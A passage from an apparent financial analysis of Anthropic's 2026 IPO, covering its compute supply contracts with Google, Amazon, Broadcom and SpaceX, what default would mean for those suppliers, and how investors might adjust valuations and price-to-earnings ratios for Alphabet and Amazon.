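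The test is too optimistic because suppliers and lenders would see the cash falling and might demand better terms long before it ran out. A low share price would also make it harder for Anthropic to raise more cash.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he saw about a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome. Anthropic has since signed most of its largest contracts, so he couldn't have known then how much revenue they would require. If Anthropic still plans this way, even its pessimistic forecast must include a lot of growth.

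### Which suppliers would get paid

Anthropic would probably stop paying SpaceX first, because it can do so legally. This would hurt SpaceX badly, since Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue.

Anthropic would have a strong reason to keep paying rent to Broadcom, because one serious default could make years of rent due at once. In April, Anthropic also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, which gives Broadcom some protection. Amazon could recover some of what Anthropic owes on its older loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic. No account of the Google contract describes a similar protection, but Google could presumably stop supplying a customer that did not pay.

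Anthropic would need to keep the chips that serve its customers, whoever owns them, because it would have no revenue without them. It would be more willing to give up the chips it uses to train new models. If it went bankrupt, a court could let it abandon some contracts, and suppliers would have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets.

### Three losses at once for Google

Google's first loss would be on its Anthropic shares. Its 13.4 percent stake was worth about $148 billion at the IPO price, and Google had paid about $33 billion for it. If the share price halved, Google would record a loss of about $74 billion, nearly two quarters of Alphabet's operating income. The stake would still be worth more than twice what Google paid, so the loss would mostly reverse gains it had already reported.

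The loss of cloud sales could take much longer to appear. Anthropic's minimum payment averages $16.5 billion a year, about 13 percent of Google Cloud's revenue at the third-quarter rate. In the 50 percent case, Anthropic could keep paying until 2029, so Google Cloud's sales might hold up for years after the share price had collapsed. If Anthropic then stopped paying, Google's annual profit would fall by nearly $16.5 billion until it found another use for the computers, because it would already have paid to build them.

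The guarantees would probably be the last part of the arrangement to cost Google money, once Fluidstack stopped paying rent. The five sites carry about $15 billion of debt, which is a rough guide to the scale, though what Google owed would depend on each lease. If Google took over the leases, it could at least use the buildings.

Google might well want the spare chips and buildings. 凤凰网 reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing from October 2026 to June 2029, so it is short of capacity. If Anthropic failed because customers preferred Gemini, Google could use the chips and buildings to serve them. If demand for AI fell generally, Google would have much less use for them, and it would lose money on its shares, cloud sales and guarantees at the same time.

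Alphabet could survive even that, because the $33 billion it has invested and the $15 billion of data-centre debt add up to a little more than one quarter's operating income. Broadcom is more exposed, since it may have to cover up to $72.5 billion of other lenders' losses and has promised Anthropic another $42 billion in notes. Broadcom also expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, so it could lose sales that would help it cover those losses.

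## How to value Anthropic, Alphabet and Amazon

Since November 2026, Anthropic, Alphabet and Amazon have all traded on the same stock exchange, and Anthropic's results affect all three share prices. Critics argue that the deals make those prices misleading. They suspect that Anthropic's suppliers pushed up its valuation by investing in it, and object that gains on Anthropic shares make Alphabet and Amazon look cheaper than they are.

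### Who set Anthropic's price

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money and $380 billion after it. Both valuations imply the same price per share. Google paid that price for its first $10 billion of shares under the April deal.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation including the new money | $380 billion | $965 billion | About $1.49 trillion |
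| Price per share, adjusted for the later split | About $25 | $58.90 | $83 |
| Value of shares sold | $30 billion | $65 billion | $119.5 billion |
| Suppliers' part of it | Less than half | At least 23 percent | 22 percent |
| Valuation divided by run-rate revenue | 27 | 21 | 22 |

The February share price is an estimate from the later rise in Amazon's holding, and the November run rate is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

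GIC and Coatue, which do not sell chips, led the February round, and lead investors normally negotiate the price. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) notes that the round also included "a portion" of the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised. Google and Amazon then bought another $15 billion of shares at the same price. Suppliers may therefore have provided as much as two-thirds of the $45 billion that Anthropic raised at that price, though Google and Amazon invested after other investors had agreed to it.

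The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the $65 billion round in May. Cloud companies provided $15 billion, or 23 percent. The announcement published by GIC (2026) also names the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix without giving amounts, so suppliers provided somewhat more than 23 percent of the total.

In November the public bought $93.5 billion of shares and seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion. The banks running the IPO used their option to buy 147 million extra shares, so Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering before fees. That is about $12 billion more than it would have received without the extra shares, enough to cover another month or two of losses if its revenue stopped growing.

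Anthropic's valuation rose slightly more slowly than its revenue, whereas it should have risen faster if the suppliers had been inflating the price. Most of the increase from $380 billion to $1.49 trillion matches an increase in sales. This does not prove that any of the three prices was right, because the ratio of valuation to revenue normally falls when growth slows.

Anthropic's share price has moved a lot since the IPO. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*). Terrats thinks two weeks of trading are a poor basis for judging the IPO. By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the IPO price, or around $120 (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*).

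Published valuations of Anthropic differ even at the same share price because they use different share counts. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses the roughly 13.3 billion shares that already existed. The Associated Press put the same day's value at about $1.75 trillion, which fits a "fully diluted" count of about 18 billion. That count adds shares Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees or in exchange for Amazon's notes. The fully diluted count is better for judging the price, because anyone who receives those extra shares will also have a claim on future profits.

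### Did outside buyers rely on the suppliers?

Robert Willens worried in the spring that companies doing business with Anthropic could influence its valuation. They had little chance to do so in the IPO, because the seven suppliers agreed to pay the same price as the public.

The suppliers' $26 billion could still have supported the price indirectly. Without it, Anthropic would have had to sell 28 percent more shares to the public or raise less money. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that orders had reached nearly seven times the 825 million shares then on offer. Investors often order more than they want when they expect a shortage. But even if only a quarter of those orders were genuine, the public could have bought the suppliers' shares as well, though perhaps at a lower price.

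Baker's argument that the suppliers' investment reassured everyone else is harder to dismiss. Buyers knew from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) and similar reports that the two companies would own more than a quarter of Anthropic. They also had much better evidence by then, because the prospectus, public from 26 October, gave Anthropic's quarterly revenue, margins and net income. In September, AllMind could find no public document with those figures.

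Buyers then paid less than many people had expected. Dina cites a Financial Times report that over the summer investors had expected a $2 trillion valuation. In early September, prices on the betting site Polymarket implied about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would end its first day worth at least that much. The IPO valuation was about 25 percent below $2 trillion. Falling technology shares explain part of the gap, since the Nasdaq 100 index had dropped 13 percent from its October peak. The rest suggests that buyers judged the company's value for themselves, although AI shares often fall further than the index.

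Investment from outsiders is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic's suppliers set its valuation. It doesn't show what Anthropic would be worth without the suppliers' chips, because investors have only been able to buy shares in a company that has them.

Nasdaq considers very large new listings for the Nasdaq 100 after seven trading days, and AllMind notes that SpaceX joined less than four weeks after its IPO. If Anthropic joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares whatever the price. The public bought only about 8.5 percent of the existing shares in the IPO, so even modest buying by index funds could move the price.

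### What Anthropic's price assumes

In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated how much free cash flow Anthropic would need to justify its $965 billion valuation. PitchBook assumed that shareholders want a return of 12 percent a year, so a company worth $965 billion in 2026 must be worth about $1.5 trillion in 2030. It also assumed that free cash flow would grow 3 percent a year after 2030, which makes a company worth about eleven times its yearly free cash flow. Anthropic would therefore need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030.

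PitchBook expected a mature Anthropic to turn 30 to 35 percent of its revenue into free cash flow if its gross margin was 40 to 50 percent. Dividing the cash flow by those percentages gives revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that from a run rate of about $50 billion in June 2026, revenue would have to grow 62 to 73 percent a year for four years. PitchBook knew of no software company that had kept up such a pace at that size.

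The estimate is sensitive to the gross margin. PitchBook valued Anthropic at $180 billion to $290 billion assuming a margin below 35 percent. Its central case was $550 billion to $875 billion, so PitchBook considered the May price too high unless growth was exceptional. It acknowledged that treating 2030 as the end of fast growth was conservative.

PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin by subtracting all compute costs, including training, from revenue. This margin was about 52 percent in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third, just inside the range that PitchBook required. The usual definition subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers and gives a margin of about 85 percent for the first half. PitchBook's stricter measure is more useful here because Anthropic would probably lose customers if it stopped training new models.

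The same method applies to later prices, assuming the same margins and four years of growth from the third-quarter run rate of $68 billion.

| Anthropic's valuation | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May) | $345 billion to $450 billion | 62 to 73 percent, from PitchBook's $50 billion |
| $1.49 trillion (IPO) | About $530 billion to $695 billion | 67 to 79 percent |
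| About $2.2 trillion (4 December) | About $770 billion to $1 trillion | 83 to 96 percent |

These calculations exclude Anthropic's cash, which makes the required revenue look somewhat too high. They also exclude the spending before 2030 that the cash will have to cover.

The IPO valuation lies within PitchBook's most optimistic range of $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, which assumed a gross margin of at least 55 percent. Anthropic met PitchBook's test of a run rate above $65 billion at the IPO. But PitchBook also listed voting control by the founders as a reason for caution, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders now holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

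Buyers at the IPO price are also assuming that Anthropic will get far more computing than it has contracted. If compute takes half of $530 billion in revenue, Anthropic would spend $265 billion on it in 2030. That is more than twice the average of about $117 billion a year that it owes between late 2027 and the end of 2030. Some of that gap could close if its payments rise towards 2030 or its chips become more efficient. Otherwise it will need more large contracts, probably with the same suppliers. The supply deals therefore matter more to Anthropic's price than the suppliers' shareholdings do.

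### Price-to-earnings ratios without the gains

A price-to-earnings ratio divides a company's market value by its profit over the past year. A low ratio can mean that the shares are cheap, or that something unusual has raised the profit. Baker argues that unrealised gains have raised profits at both Amazon and Alphabet. He calculates that Amazon's ratio rises from 21 to nearly 40 when he uses operating profit instead, and that Alphabet's rises from roughly 15 to 20.

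Baker's Amazon figure is a little too high. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon earned $79.5 billion of operating income and recorded about $67 billion of gains on Anthropic, using the $50.5 billion second-quarter markup that AllMind found in Amazon's filing. The gains were 46 percent of the two combined, close to Baker's "roughly half", and removing them raises the ratio from 21 to 39. But the ratio covers twelve months, and the gains came in nine of them. If Amazon had the same operating income in the last quarter of 2025 as in the first quarter of 2026, and no gains, then gains made up 39 percent of the year's profit and the corrected ratio is about 35.

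His Alphabet ratio of 20 is too low. He puts the company's stock gains at $77 billion, or about a third of the year's profit, but removing a third of the profit would raise a ratio of 15 to 22.5, not 20. The $77 billion also seems to cover only the second quarter, when Alphabet's gains were $99.0 billion before tax and would have been about $77 billion after it. Over nine months, its gains were about $127 billion before tax. On the same assumption about late 2025, they made up 44 percent of the year's profit, and removing them raises the ratio to about 27.

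| | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ratio, according to Baker | 21 | About 15 |
| Baker's ratio without the gains | Nearly 40 | About 20 |
| Recalculated over twelve months | About 35 | About 27 |

The ratio of 15 is less certain than the size of the correction for the gains. Gerut reported that a fall of more than 11 percent in Alphabet's shares in late October wiped out more than $280 billion, which implies a market value of about $2.5 trillion. A ratio of 15 implies about $3.4 trillion. At $2.5 trillion, Alphabet's ratio would have been about 11 with the gains and 20 without them.

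Baker is right about the main point, because anyone who relied on the reported ratios would have thought both companies were much cheaper than they were. But a large part of Alphabet's gains came from SpaceX, not Anthropic.

His adjustment also overcorrects slightly. He removes the gains on the Anthropic stake from profit but leaves the stake's value in the market price, so the corrected ratio compares the price of the whole company with the profit from only part of it. Someone who buys Amazon also gets its stake in Anthropic, which has value even though its past gains will not recur.

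Misleading ratios do not necessarily lead to misleading share prices. Investors were looking at more than reported profit when Alphabet's shares fell in October, even though Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. One portfolio manager quoted by Gerut blamed "everything else", including slower growth in search, and investors were also worried about negative free cash flow.

### How much the Google contract adds to Alphabet's profit

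Alphabet does not publish what it earns from Anthropic, so this is a rough estimate. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $16.5 billion a year, about 13 percent of Google Cloud's revenue at the third-quarter rate. At Google Cloud's average margin of 36.2 percent, Google would earn about $6 billion a year from the contract. Alphabet's operating income was running at about $162 billion a year, so Anthropic would contribute just under 4 percent of that.

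The estimate assumes that Anthropic buys only the minimum, spreads it evenly and is as profitable as the average customer. Changing those assumptions gives a wider range:

| Assumption | Effect on Alphabet's yearly operating income |
|---|---|
| Minimum spending at the average margin | $6 billion, or just under 4 percent |
| Minimum spending at a 20 percent margin | $3.3 billion, or 2 percent |
| The reported $40 billion a year at the average margin | $14.5 billion, or 9 percent |
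| Anthropic stops paying and the computers stand idle | A loss of up to $16.5 billion, or 10 percent |

The estimate leaves out the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 and the fees Google earns by reselling Claude. EconoTimes reports that marketplaces handled about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts Anthropic's total revenue for that period at $33.2 billion. At the 2025 fee rate of 16 percent, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have shared about $2.3 billion in fees, which probably cost them little to earn.

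Measuring the contract as a share of current profit also understates its importance to investors who are paying for growth. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by about $15 billion in a year, and Anthropic's minimum spending under the contract averages $4.1 billion a quarter. If Anthropic was already spending at that pace and had spent very little a year earlier, it provided more than 25% of the growth. The real share could be much lower, because Google is still building much of the capacity. Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion on construction and equipment in 2027, up from $200 billion in 2026, so its investors need to know how much of Google Cloud's growth depends on one customer.

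### Valuing the shares step by step

An investor can correct for these problems with published figures. For Alphabet or Amazon, the calculation has four steps.

1. Add up operating income for the last four quarters and subtract tax, leaving out every gain and loss on shares. Removing only the gains would make a company look worse in good quarters without making it look better in bad ones.

2. Value the Anthropic stake at its market price and subtract it from the company's market value. For Amazon, include the shares it can obtain from its notes. The stake should count only once, so an investor who adds it separately should not also put a multiple on the gains it produced. The same applies to adding up the value of the AI industry, because the market values of Alphabet and Amazon already include part of Anthropic's.

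3. Take the estimated profit from Anthropic's cloud contract out of operating income and value it separately. Use the minimum commitment, stop at the contract's end date, and discount the profit at the rate for Anthropic's own shares, since the payments depend on Anthropic's success. PitchBook's 12 percent is a reasonable choice.

4. Reduce the stake and the contract together, then repeat the test with lower profits from other cloud customers. Treating these as independent risks would make the company look safer than it is, because weak demand for AI would hurt all of them.

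The table applies these steps to both companies, with their market values estimated from Baker's reported ratios. The calculations use a 22 percent tax rate, the IPO price of $83, the earlier assumption about late 2025 and the assumption that AWS earns Google Cloud's margin on Anthropic's contract.

| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated market value | $3.4 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Operating profit after tax, last four quarters | $125 billion | $81 billion |
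| Anthropic stake | $148 billion | $289 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum contract, valued today | $20 billion | $17 billion |
| Price of the remaining business, as a multiple of its profit | 26 | 32 |
| Fall in value if the stake and contract became worthless | 5 percent | 11 percent |
| The same, with other cloud profit down by a third | 13 percent | 31 percent |

Alphabet's multiple also excludes its SpaceX shares, worth about $83 billion at the end of September. The last row assumes investors keep paying the same multiple for the remaining profit. They would probably pay less in a slump, so the fall could be larger. Google's lease guarantees and the cost of idle computers would add to its losses.

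Alphabet and Amazon each hold Anthropic shares worth several times as much as their minimum cloud contracts with Anthropic. Their shareholders therefore have more to lose from a fall in Anthropic's share price than from losing the cloud revenue. Debate about the April deals has nonetheless concentrated on Google's cloud revenue. Amazon's shareholders are about twice as exposed to Anthropic's share price as Alphabet's, although Google promised the larger investment in April.

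The stake's value also depends heavily on the date. Nolan reported that Amazon valued its holding at about $74 billion in the spring, using February's price. With later purchases and all its notes converted, the holding was worth $289 billion at the IPO price and would be worth about $418 billion at $120 a share. An investor who doubts that Anthropic can reach the revenue needed to justify its share price should value the stake below its market price in step 2.

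An investor valuing Anthropic can start with its operating result, because most of its $104 billion net loss over nine months came from revaluing its notes. The investor can then estimate Anthropic's revenue in 2030, subtract the cost of the computing needed to earn it, and compare the remaining cash with PitchBook's requirement, scaled to the current share price. The estimate should include the cost of computing that Anthropic has not yet contracted for. It should also account for the shares Anthropic will issue to employees, lenders and suppliers, which will reduce each existing shareholder's part of the profit.
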